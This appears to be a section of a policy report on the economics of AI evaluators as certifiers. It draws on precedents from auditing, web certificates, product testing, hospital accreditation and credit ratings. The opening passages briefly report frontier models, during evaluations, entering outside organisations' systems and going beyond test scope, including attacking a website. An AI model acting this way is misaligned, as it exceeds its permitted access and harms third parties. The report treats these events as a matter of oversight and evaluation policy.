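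Irregular later wrote that it had waited to publish its own account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. But when The Record covered that account, only three developers had come forward, and Google, which had known since late July, apparently had not. An evaluator with many clients has promised all of them confidentiality, so when its tests fail, the public may have to wait for the slowest client to comment. The organisations whose systems the models entered were not clients and had no contractual say in the timing.

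### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Nothing in these accounts shows that the open connection made a dangerous model look safe. But a different fault in a shared test could easily do so, and it would affect the same clients.

Suppose four developers' models all have the same flaw, and any certifier misses it 10% of the time. If the developers share one certifier's result, all four go unwarned 10% of the time. If each has its own certifier, and the certifiers' mistakes are unrelated, all four go unwarned 0.01% of the time (0.1⁴). The middle column of the table assumes that the four certifiers share a blind spot that accounts for half of each one's misses.

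| | One shared result | Four certifiers, common blind spot | Four unrelated certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four developers go unwarned | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| At least one goes unwarned | 10% | 23% | 34% |
| Average number unwarned | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average number of misses is the same in every column, so adding certifiers doesn't by itself reduce it. With more certifiers, it is more common for at least one developer to go unwarned, but less common for all of them to go unwarned at the same time.

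Whether that is an improvement depends largely on whether a certifier that finds the flaw can warn the other developers. If its contract forbids it to tell anyone but its client, the other developers gain nothing. If it can warn them, the flaw survives only when all four certifiers miss it, which is a thousand times less likely with four unrelated certifiers than with one. Even without warnings, a joint failure may be worse than the same number of separate ones, because users of an unsafe model gain nothing by switching to another with the same flaw.

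Auditors tend to miss the same things, so real evaluators are probably closer to the middle column than to the right-hand one. In the middle column, all four still miss the flaw 5% of the time, only half as often as a single evaluator. A second evaluator that works differently may therefore be worth more than three that work alike.

It also isn't necessary to duplicate every assessment. If one evaluator assesses all four developers and an unrelated one repeats the assessment of one of them, both miss the flaw only 1% of the time. As long as the second evaluator shares what it finds, that single repeat removes nine tenths of the joint risk. In the Irregular case, Anthropic's review of its own records served much the same purpose as a repeat assessment. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and OpenAI knew by Wednesday.

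### What a shared evaluator can learn

That quick warning is also an argument for a shared evaluator. Once Irregular knew about the fault, it could disable the affected test and tell its other clients. If four evaluators had built similar tests with similar faults, each might have had to discover the problem on its own.

A shared evaluator also sees rare events more often. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluator that runs 5,000 simulations for one client has a 39% chance of recording at least one incident. If it runs 20,000 for four clients, the chance is 86%.

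A certifier shared by many developers can also compare them, which is hard to do when each has its own evaluator with its own tests. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had trouble during an evaluation in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's models. Those counts alone don't show which developer's models behaved better, because that also depends on how many runs each had. The institute has that information, but neither developer could have made the comparison from its own records.

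Such comparisons can correct what a developer says about itself. Google presented its model's decision to stop as evidence of good training. Irregular, which had watched several developers' models attack the same website, wrote that the site was easy for most frontier models to exploit and that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any one of them. But a company that sells to all of these developers also has a commercial reason not to rank them.

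The weak point of this argument is that an evaluator learns from its records only if someone reads them. Irregular had worked for all four developers but learned of the problem from one of them. Reading the records is also expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, wider review by Anthropic and notes that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so a company that doesn't look has nothing to report.

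Contracts can also prevent lessons from spreading. A commentary in SC Media recommends a clause that requires an evaluator to notify every client whose tests ran in a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. An evaluator could do this without revealing anything about another client's model. The clause would let a shared evaluator keep most of its advantage in learning, but it would not help with faults that nobody finds.

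### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

OpenAI and Anthropic have said they are continuing to work with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. This may well be the right decision, because Irregular cooperated, and few evaluators would admit a mistake if doing so always lost them their clients. But the developers have few alternatives, so it is hard to know whether they could have left if they had wanted to.

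Accounting offers a clearer case of a certifier that the authorities hesitated to remove. Until 2002 five large firms audited most of the world's big companies. That March, US prosecutors indicted one of them, Arthur Andersen, for obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Clients began to leave at once. A jury convicted the firm in June, and since the Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept audits from a convicted firm, Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

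Most of Andersen's public clients went to the four remaining firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. In 2003 the GAO found that these four audited 78% of US public companies, and that those companies accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. Few smaller audit firms had the staff or the international offices to audit a multinational.

Two years later, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG. The firm admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in taxes through fraudulent tax shelters. An indictment might have destroyed it as quickly as Andersen's had, leaving three firms. Some large companies would have had even fewer choices, because US rules bar an auditor from selling many kinds of consulting to a company it audits. A company that used two of the three remaining firms for such consulting would have had only one possible auditor,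 unless it gave up some of that consulting.

In August 2005 the Department of Justice agreed to defer KPMG's prosecution and eventually drop the charge if the firm kept to certain terms. KPMG paid $456 million, accepted permanent limits on its tax business and let an outside monitor oversee its compliance. Prosecutors also charged nine individuals, most of them former KPMG partners. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. He didn't say how much the number of remaining audit firms had mattered, and the department's guidelines already told prosecutors to consider harm to bystanders. Still, most observers at the time connected the decision with Andersen, and prosecutors probably did too.

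The settlement had the merit of punishing the part of the firm that had broken the law while letting the audit practice, which was not accused of anything, keep serving its clients. But the other three firms could also see that prosecutors would try hard to keep a fourth firm in business. If clients and authorities cannot do without a certifier, being caught costs it a smaller share of its revenue, so it takes a higher chance of being caught to keep it honest. Better inspections of its audits can raise that chance, but inspectors face the same problem as prosecutors if nobody dares to impose the only penalty severe enough to matter to the certifier.

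### How browsers removed Symantec

Until 2017, Symantec was one of the largest issuers of web certificates, the small files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website and not an imitation. A certificate works only if browsers trust its issuer. Symantec was too big for browser makers to stop trusting overnight, so they phased out that trust over about a year. Google's engineers cited a Firefox measurement in which Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of all the checks browsers made, though they warned that this overstated its share of websites.

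Symantec had allowed partner companies to approve certificates without supervising them properly. In March 2017 Google's engineers said that this cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and called Google's claims exaggerated. After months of public argument, Google settled on a timetable in September 2017:

- From December 1, 2017, Chrome would not trust any new certificate from Symantec's old systems.
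- In April 2018, Chrome would stop trusting those that Symantec had issued before June 2016.
- In October 2018, it would stop trusting the rest.

The older certificates were distrusted first because outsiders could not examine all of them. After an earlier lapse, Google had required Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs, but only from June 2016.

Meanwhile, Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a smaller competitor, for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert. DigiCert checked the customers again and replaced their certificates for free. Customers could also switch to another provider. Even with a year's notice, some customers didn't act in time. In October 2018 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox was about to reject.

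Browser makers could do this to Symantec, though prosecutors were reluctant to do it to KPMG, partly because Google and Mozilla didn't need Symantec's services and could enforce their decision with a software update. Many other companies also issued certificates in the same format. They could take on a great many customers without hiring many people, because checking that someone controls a website can take minutes and much of the work was already automatic. An audit of a multinational, by contrast, takes months, and a new auditor first has to learn how the company works.

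The sale probably also made the removal easier. Symantec's owners received a good price for a business that was about to lose most of its value, so they had a reason to cooperate. But a certifier that expects it could sell its clients for $950 million has less to fear from losing its recognition. A stricter arrangement might let the clients move but give the certifier little or nothing for them.

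### Preparing to remove an AI evaluator

Frontier evaluation is more like auditing than like issuing web certificates, so removing a certifier would be difficult without preparation. A threat to withdraw a certifier's recognition is believable only if its clients can go elsewhere, which depends first of all on other certifiers having spare capacity.

The earlier queue example gives a rough idea of how much spare capacity is needed. Suppose five teams can each complete about 8.7 assessments a year and each receives seven requests, with an average wait of 25 weeks. If one team loses its recognition, the other four have to share 35 requests, or 8.75 each. This is slightly more than they can complete, so the queue grows without limit. To keep the wait at 25 weeks after losing a team, all five would have to accept only 5.6 requests each in normal years, a fifth fewer than before. If there were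 only two teams, each would have to accept 3.5, half as many as before. Each evaluator therefore needs the most spare capacity where there are the fewest evaluators, which is also where the threat of removal is weakest.

When Andersen collapsed, though, many of its partners and staff moved to the remaining firms, often along with their clients. Similarly, if an AI evaluator lost its recognition because its managers had slanted reports, most of its researchers could do the same work elsewhere. Other evaluators would then need less spare capacity, provided they could hire quickly and developers accepted people from a discredited firm.

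A new evaluator also needs the old one's records to avoid starting again. The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every test run, with the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. The record is meant to let clients find out later whether a fault affected their tests, but it would also give a successor a good starting point. Some of the material is sensitive, since an evaluator may regard its test questions as its main asset and a developer won't want transcripts of attacks to circulate. Irregular itself recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which is much easier than negotiating during a scandal. A regulator or another trusted body could hold copies and release them only if the evaluator failed.

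The transfer of clients also needs a plan, and the EU's AI Act already has one for notified bodies. If a notified body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. The second body must also finish its own assessment within twelve months of the withdrawal, and the authorities must ensure that the first body's files are kept. This is sensible, but it relies on another body being willing to take over, possibly when all of them are busy. During the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices, it would have been hard to find one with time to spare.

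No comparable plan exists for frontier evaluators. Illinois and the White House Accord both let developers choose their own auditors, so there is no recognition to withdraw, and a developer whose auditor proved unreliable would have to find a replacement by itself.

Temporary measures would help. When the SEC saw that Andersen might collapse, it allowed clients that could not get audited accounts in time to file unaudited ones and supply the audit later. A regulator could likewise give an AI developer a few months to replace its auditor, on condition that it postponed its riskiest releases. Without that condition, a developer might benefit from losing its auditor just before a launch. A regulator could also withdraw only part of an evaluator's recognition. An evaluator that had run careless cyber tests could lose its recognition for those and keep it for others, much as KPMG gave up part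 of its tax business and went on auditing.

Developers could also keep a second evaluator ready. Most of the delay in changing evaluators would come from vetting staff, arranging secure access and learning how the developer works. If a second evaluator repeated one part of the developer's assessment each year, much of this work would be done before an emergency. The repeat would take some of the specialists' scarce time, but in the four-developer example it would also supply the independent repeat that reduces the chance of a joint miss from 10% to 1%.

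## Certification monopolies and how they were opened

A developer can keep a second evaluator ready only if one exists. In some industries, a single certifier has held most of the market for decades. Economic theory is divided on whether this harms the people who rely on its certificates. A monopolist has little reason to tell them much, but it may have more to lose by lying.

### Why a monopolist may reveal only a pass

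*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that never lies but decides how much of what it learns to publish. The seller knows how good its product is, but buyers don't. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish. The seller then decides whether to pay for a test, and buyers bid for the product using whatever information they have.

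A monopoly certifier can profit while revealing very little. Suppose a product is worth anything from 0 to 1 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and testing costs nothing. The certifier charges just under 0.5 and publishes only that it tested the product. If all sellers pay, tested products are worth 0.5 on average, so buyers bid 0.5. Buyers take a refusal to test as a sign that the product is worthless and bid nothing, so every seller is better off paying. The certifier collects nearly the whole value of the products, and buyers learn nothing new.

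If the certifier published exact scores instead, sellers whose products fell below some cutoff value would skip the test. Untested products would then sell for their average value, which is half the cutoff. A seller at the cutoff earns the same with or without the test after paying the fee, so the cutoff is twice the fee. The most profitable fee is 0.25, at which half the sellers pay. The certifier then earns an average of 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it could earn by publishing almost nothing.

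Real certifiers do publish some information. In the model, this happens when some products have negative value to buyers. Certifying those products would lower the value of the certificate, so the certifier does best to reveal only whether a product meets the minimum quality at which it is worth having. Sellers far above that minimum would like buyers to know, but the monopolist doesn't offer to certify how far above it they are.

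If a rival certifier enters and sells exact scores for 0.3, a seller whose product is worth 0.9 can keep 0.6, while the old certificate left it with almost nothing. Every seller whose product is worth more than 0.3 has some reason to switch. The products left under the old certificate are worth 0.15 on average, far less than its fee, so nobody buys it any more. If competition then pushed the price of a score down to 0.05, all but the worst tenth of sellers would pay to reveal their quality. Lizzeri concludes that competition can lead to full disclosure. It doesn't have to, because the outcome also depends on what buyers believe about sellers without a certificate.

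Pass/fail certificates are common, but they don't prove that a certifier is exploiting its position. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, typically keeps exact test results confidential. It also argues that a coarse grade, such as pass/fail, can attract mediocre firms that would avoid an exact score, so the public may learn more than it would from exact scores.

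Lizzeri also treats the quality of each product as fixed. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), sellers choose the quality, and a certifier raises it, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. An AI developer that gets the same certificate for adequate safeguards as for excellent ones has less reason to build excellent ones.

### Why honesty may favour a single certifier

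DeAngelo argued that an auditor with more clients has more to lose from a scandal. Strausz (2005), in *Honest certification and the threat of capture*, extends a similar idea to its logical conclusion, a market with one certifier.

In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one product, again worth between 0 and 1. An honest certifier charges a fee *p*, spends *c* on the test and publishes the exact value. Before testing, however, the certifier can instead offer to certify the product at the top value of 1 in exchange for a bribe. Buyers discover the true value after using the product. If the certifier has lied, they never believe it again.

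How large a bribe could it get? A producer with a poor product would sell it uncertified for *p*, the average value of uncertified products. With a false certificate it would get 1, so it would pay up to 1 − *p*. Some of this may be lost on the way, for instance if the bribe takes the form of a consulting contract, so the certifier values each dollar of it at *λ*, which is at most 1. Strausz's condition for honesty can then be written as

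*N* × (1 − 2*p*) × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *λ* × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the future profit a certifier gives up by lying. *N* is the number of producers still to come, with later ones counted for less because the certifier cares less about distant income. A share 1 − 2*p* of them will buy a certificate, and each sale earns *p* − *c*. The table shows how large *N* must be if testing is free and bribes lose no value. The last column assumes four certifiers share the producers equally.

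| Fee | Future producers needed, one certifier | Future producers needed, four certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 84 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 0.29 | 5.8 | 23 |
| 0.40 | 7.5 | 30 |

A certifier that earns little on each job has little reason to protect its reputation, so very low fees are dangerous. Strausz shows that honesty may require a fee even higher than the one a monopolist would choose, which is 0.25 in this example. Here, though, the higher fee hardly helps. Dividing the market among four certifiers matters far more, because each then has only a quarter as much future business to lose if buyers stop trusting it.

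Strausz then lets certifiers compete on price. They undercut one another until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers can still believe them, and at that fee only a certifier with the whole market stays honest. The result is a monopoly that charges a low fee, because certifiers had to compete for the market.

He also applies the argument to the American law passed after the Enron scandal that restricted the consulting auditors could sell to their clients. He suggests that the law may have made dishonesty more attractive by reducing auditors' future income. This is a fair objection to strictly separating auditing from other services, but the consulting contracts may themselves have been bribes. The law reduced both the reward for honesty and clients' means of paying for dishonesty, and the model alone isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

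### Where the two models part

| Assumption | Lizzeri | Strausz |
|---|---|---|
| Can the certifier lie? | No | Yes, for a bribe |
| What does it publish? | As much as it chooses | An exact value |
| How long does it work? | One round | Indefinitely |
| Do buyers discover the truth? | Not needed | Yes, after each purchase |
| What do rivals change? | They can force more disclosure | They leave each certifier with less to lose |

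*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) connects how much a certifier discloses to the risk of bribery. If a certifier reveals almost nothing, a producer has no reason to bribe it, because there is no better grade to buy. But when producers choose their quality, buyers need information to reward the good ones, so withholding it is a poor way to prevent bribery.

Strausz's case for a single certifier depends heavily on buyers discovering the truth. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters will never find out whether it could also have helped a criminal make a pathogen. If nobody checks, a sole evaluator of such AI models would have a great deal to lose by issuing a false certificate but very little chance of being caught. Buyers in Strausz's model can also stop relying on the certifier. They can't do this when the law requires a certificate and recognises only one or two bodies to issue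 it, as American rules on workplace equipment did for many years.

### Two laboratories named in the rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, has required employers since the early 1970s to use tested equipment for certain purposes. The requirement covers much electrical equipment. OSHA's final rule in the *Federal Register* (1988) counts 23 provisions that named Underwriters Laboratories (UL), Factory Mutual, or both. Thirteen required their approval. For example, a vehicle transporting explosives could carry only fire extinguishers that one of them had listed or approved. Eight others, in most cases, used the names to define or illustrate "approved" equipment. The remaining two gave them as examples of a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", a term that OSHA had never defined.

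Even the examples protected the incumbents. MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, could claim to be an organisation "such as" UL, but it had no way to prove this to OSHA. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a trade-magazine history that clearly sides with MET, describes what followed:

- In 1973 OSHA published a procedure for accrediting laboratories. MET applied in May 1974, but about a month later OSHA proposed to revoke the procedure, which it had never put into effect.
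- In 1976 and again a year later, the Federal Trade Commission complained that the rules shut out competent laboratories. OSHA promised a solution but took no further action.
- In 1982 MET sued. OSHA settled the next year and agreed to remove the names and create a workable procedure.
- In January 1984 OSHA admitted that it had in effect sponsored a "duopoly", and perhaps a monopoly, because only one of the two laboratories tested some of the equipment. It then missed its deadline for a final rule.
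- In 1987 MET sued again, and a federal judge gave OSHA 120 days.

OSHA published the rule in April 1988. The incumbents had not fought to keep their position. At a hearing in 1984, a UL representative said, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." OSHA, which had other priorities and expected an accreditation programme to be expensive, seems to have caused most of the delay. Its lawyer told the judge that protecting workers was a little more important than protecting a competitive interest. He had a point, but recognising a second competent laboratory in 1974 would not have made any worker less safe.

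### What OSHA opened in 1988

Under the new rule, any laboratory could apply for recognition. It had to show that it could do the tests, inspected factories, controlled the use of its label, was independent of manufacturers and employers, and handled complaints fairly. Recognition lasted five years and covered specified types of equipment, so a laboratory could enter with a single product, such as safety cans for fuel, which was much cheaper than matching UL's whole range.

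OSHA considered letting laboratories declare themselves qualified but decided against it, partly because employers could not easily have told competent laboratories from incompetent ones. In *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), OSHA also refused to let manufacturers' own declarations replace outside approval. It had opened the market to more certifiers but still required outside certification.

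The two incumbents, UL and Factory Mutual, started with an advantage over the other laboratories. OSHA recognised them for five years without an application, because it feared a gap in which employers couldn't buy approved equipment. MET became the first newly recognised laboratory about 15 years after it applied. It could use only a few dozen listed test standards and one site, and it needed OSHA's approval to add more, while UL could adopt new standards at once and open laboratories abroad. When the five years ended in 1993, OSHA let the incumbents' temporary status continue while it reviewed their applications, and MET sued for a third time.

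OSHA then faced a problem like the one prosecutors had with KPMG. Its lead auditor had concluded that several UL programmes, including some that relied on tests by UL's customers, appeared to go beyond what OSHA's interpretation of the rules allowed. Shutting UL out would have disrupted billions of dollars of trade, and nobody had shown that the programmes were unsafe. In March 1995, about a month after a court ordered it to finish the review, OSHA issued a new interpretation that allowed laboratories to accept manufacturers' test data under certain conditions. UL got full recognition in June. The new interpretation made competition fairer because it applied to every recognised laboratory, but OSHA had changed its interpretation to suit a certifier it could hardly do without.

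### Market shares and quality after 1988

Before the market was opened, OSHA estimated that the testing its rules required was worth $70 million to $100 million a year. UL received $50 million of this, or 50% to 71%, and Factory Mutual received $5 million. Independent laboratories received $5 million to $10 million, and laboratories affiliated with manufacturers received most of the rest. OSHA also thought manufacturers would pay even a large increase in fees, because testing was a small part of a product's cost. UL therefore had little reason to keep its fees low or test products quickly.

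By 1995 more than ten laboratories had recognition, but Compliance Engineering still put UL's share at 80% or more for listings of electrical appliances and equipment, and well over 90% for components. UL thus remained dominant seven years after the rule changed, although these shares don't show that it grew, because the 1988 estimates cover a different market. Manufacturers could nevertheless get competing quotes, and the magazine reports lower costs and much shorter waits. A small rival can improve an incumbent's service without taking many of its customers, if those customers could plausibly leave.

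OSHA removed the names of particular laboratories from its rules but then assigned too few staff to recognize many new ones. It had expected 25 to 50 laboratories to apply. GAO's *Product Safety Laboratories* (2012) found that 15 had recognition and that four OSHA staff members handled all applications as well as the audits of existing laboratories. The 13 applications approved in the previous five years had each taken between one and five years. Of the 29 still pending, 12 had been under review for more than five years, which is how long an approval lasts. Some of these came from recognized laboratories that wanted to renew or extend their recognition, but the same four people also reviewed applications from new laboratories.

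The effect on safety is harder to establish. OSHA judged in 1988 that the old system had produced safe equipment, and it reserved the right to check approved products on the market. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often products approved by different laboratories later proved dangerous, before or after the market opened to competition. Lower prices and shorter waits are real benefits, but they would also result if laboratories did less work.

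### The Joint Commission and Medicare

American hospitals provide better evidence on quality, because the government repeated some of the certifier's work. In 1951 several medical and hospital associations founded what is now the Joint Commission, which inspects hospitals and accredits those that meet its standards. Hospital "accreditation" is what this report calls certification, because the Joint Commission checks the hospitals themselves.

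When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in 1965, it needed a quick way to decide which hospitals were good enough to be paid. It wrote into the law that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission would count as meeting most of Medicare's requirements. Other hospitals could have a state agency inspect them. The government could also approve other accreditors, and it approved one run by the osteopathic profession, but they had to apply and show that their standards were adequate. The Joint Commission did not have to apply, and the agency in charge of Medicare could not withdraw its status.

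In 1972 Congress authorised validation surveys, in which state inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals and check them against Medicare's requirements. They work much like the back-checks in Gujarat. In 2004 the GAO reported the results for 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited, surveyed in fiscal years 2000 to 2002:

| Result of the state surveys | Number |
|---|---|
| Accredited hospitals surveyed | 500 |
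| Hospitals with at least one serious deficiency | 157 (31%) |
| Of these, hospitals where the Joint Commission had found no such deficiency | 123 (78%) |

If the state inspectors were right, an accredited hospital had a 69% chance of meeting all the requirements. That figure counts a hospital against the Joint Commission even if it failed only one requirement. Across all 500 hospitals, the inspectors judged individual requirements about 11,000 times and found deficiencies only 2% of the time. Accreditation was therefore weak evidence that a hospital had no serious fault, but fairly strong evidence that it met any given requirement.

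The Joint Commission missed about 69% of the individual deficiencies that state inspectors found. Many of these concerned the building, such as fire protection, and a second inspector can confirm such problems more easily than problems with the quality of medical care. Some deficiencies may have arisen between the two visits, or the inspectors may have read a requirement differently. These are reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they probably don't fully explain such a high miss rate.

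The GAO recommended that Congress give Medicare's administrators the same power over the Joint Commission as they had over other accreditors. Congress did so in July 2008, and from July 2010 the Joint Commission had to apply for recognition and renew it. In September 2008 the government approved a new competitor, DNV, a company with roots in Norwegian ship inspection. DNV visits hospitals every year and combines Medicare's requirements with an ISO standard for quality management. The old law already allowed DNV's approval, so the main legal change was that the government could now withdraw the Joint Commission's recognition.

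### Did rival accreditors improve hospitals?

The best-known comparison of hospital accreditors is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), which covered about 4.2 million older patients at 4,400 hospitals from 2014 to 2017. It found no significant difference in death or readmission rates between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by other bodies. Accreditation itself also made little difference. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at hospitals inspected only by state agencies.

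These are correlations, and hospitals choose their accreditor. Competition might also have improved the Joint Commission and its rivals equally, and a comparison between them would miss that benefit. A study of hospitals before and after 2008 would also be hard to interpret, because the Joint Commission had already switched to unannounced visits in 2006. The rivals seem to have done no obvious harm to patients and brought no obvious improvement.

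Other accreditors didn't take much of the market either. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the 3,337 accredited hospitals in the study, or 85%. Hospitals had trained their staff to its standards, and many insurers and state licensing rules relied on its accreditation, so switching could cost a hospital more than the difference in fees.

Competition also did not bring the disclosure that Lizzeri's model allows for. In 2017 Medicare's administrators proposed that accreditors publish their inspection reports, but they dropped the proposal within months because federal law restricted their disclosure. A hospital that wanted to stand out could still have published its own report. Buyers in the model assume the worst of a seller that discloses nothing, but a patient in an emergency is unlikely to ask for an inspection report.

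### Which routes to monopoly exist in AI evaluation

Legal privilege protected UL and the Joint Commission, but it can't fully explain their dominance, because both kept most of their customers after losing that privilege. By then, buyers, insurers and officials relied on their reputations, and a rival needed years to earn the same trust. Rivals also faced other barriers to entry. In hospital accreditation the main one was the cost to hospitals of switching, while new testing laboratories needed equipment and factory inspectors and had to wait in OSHA's queue.

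None of the AI rules described earlier names a particular evaluator, which would be the most direct way to create a monopoly. The Illinois law comes closest to the old problem because it requires "demonstrated competence". A new auditor, like MET before 1988, has no working procedure for demonstrating its competence to the state in advance. A cautious developer may therefore prefer an auditor whose competence nobody is likely to dispute, much as a cautious employer would have bought equipment with a UL label. A law that listed a few well-known evaluators would strengthen this preference, even if it presented them only as examples.

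Reputation already matters a great deal when developers choose an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which may well be the best choice for each of them, but every such contract also gives METR experience that a newcomer lacks. A new product laboratory can demonstrate its skill by buying a toaster and testing it. A new AI evaluator can build a record on public models, but it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or observe how the company handles risks. Developers therefore have some control over who becomes qualified to evaluate them.

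New AI evaluators may also find it harder to enter the market than UL's rivals did. UL had written most of the test standards that American laboratories used, but the standards were published, so a rival could test to them from its first day. Frontier evaluators have good reason to keep many of their tests secret, so a new evaluator would still have to write its own after a regulator recognised it.

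## What competition between certifiers does to standards

After OSHA opened the market, manufacturers that disliked UL's fees or waiting times could use another certifier. A choice of certifiers also lets a company switch when its current one is about to fail it. Competition between certifiers seems to have made certificates less reliable in credit rating and vehicle testing but more reliable in kosher food.

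### How certifier shopping works

A company asks several certifiers for a verdict, or for an informal indication of what it would be. It picks the most lenient, pays that certifier and publishes the result. Outsiders never hear about the other verdicts. The stricter certifiers lose the fee and probably the client's later business, so some of them become more lenient. Those that don't will lose business, which lowers the average standard even if no individual certifier changes its own.

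The practice is best known from credit rating, where agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the grade. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the agency Moody's, as saying that a bank that got a disappointing rating could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

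Shopping for a certifier does damage even when every certifier is honest. In the earlier case, 40% of developers comply, and a certifier passes 95% of compliant developers and 20% of the rest. Suppose the certifiers' mistakes are unrelated, and a developer needs only one pass and can hide any failures.

| Certifiers asked | Non-compliant developers that get at least one pass | Credibility of the certificate |
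|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% |
| 3 | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% |

Each certifier is as careful in the last row as in the first. The certificate also looks the same, so customers can't correct for the number of certifiers the developer asked unless they know it.

The damage depends on how much the certifiers disagree. If they all made the same mistakes, a second opinion would not help a shopper, and credibility would stay at 76%. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why credit ratings became too favourable only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their model, each agency's forecast is right on average, but as assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more and issuers gain more from collecting several.

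If the certifiers' errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the highest of three is 0.85 too high. Choosing the highest of three therefore adds less than two points out of 100 when the standard deviation is two points, and more than eight when it is ten.

### When two agencies do worse than one

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) also allow the agencies to lie. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *d*. An agency receives a signal that is correct with probability *e* and shows the issuer its rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy and publish it.

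An agency with a bad signal can tell the truth and earn nothing, because the issuer won't buy a bad rating. If it reports a good rating instead, it collects the fee but damages its reputation if the investment defaults. In simplified form, lying pays when

fee > *e* × *d* × cost to reputation

If the signal is right 80% of the time and half of bad investments default, the agency lies whenever the fee exceeds 40% of what a scandal would cost it. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in boom years, when more investors take ratings at face value and a scandal costs the agency less.

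The argument depends on some investors trusting inflated ratings. Sophisticated investors recognize an inflated rating and pay less for the security, but a pension fund manager whose salary hardly depends on the fund's returns may not bother to check. Regulations that allow a fund to buy only highly rated securities can have the same effect, because the manager then needs the rating more than information about the security.

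A second agency could give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer buy only the better rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit for a broad range of assumptions, so that two agencies serve the market worse than one. When they extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on its later business, one agency always serves the market better. This is close to Strausz's conclusion about bribery, though here a monopoly also helps by preventing the issuer from shopping for a better rating.

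### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated US credit rating for most of its history. Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded after 1997, partly by buying competitors. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. They compared industries where Fitch gained a lot with industries where it gained little, and removed differences that were constant within an industry or common to a whole year. Ratings by the older agencies got worse in three ways:

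- They rose. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, roughly one company in five had a rating one step better, for instance A instead of A−. With controls for each company's finances, it was one in nine, and the result was statistically weaker.
- They explained less of the difference in the interest rates that investors demanded on bonds.
- They predicted defaults less well. In one analysis of S&P's ratings, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

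Higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer. It is harder to explain the weaker link with defaults that way.

Certifier shopping can't explain these results either. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot hide an unfavourable rating by refusing to buy it. A rule forcing companies to disclose every rating would therefore not have prevented the decline. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, and so weakened the incentive to be accurate.

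Fitch's share did not vary at random across industries, so something else could have both attracted Fitch and made ratings less accurate. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was unrelated to industry profits or to demand for debt, and that companies' accounts predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. These findings make a common cause less likely but can't rule it out. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

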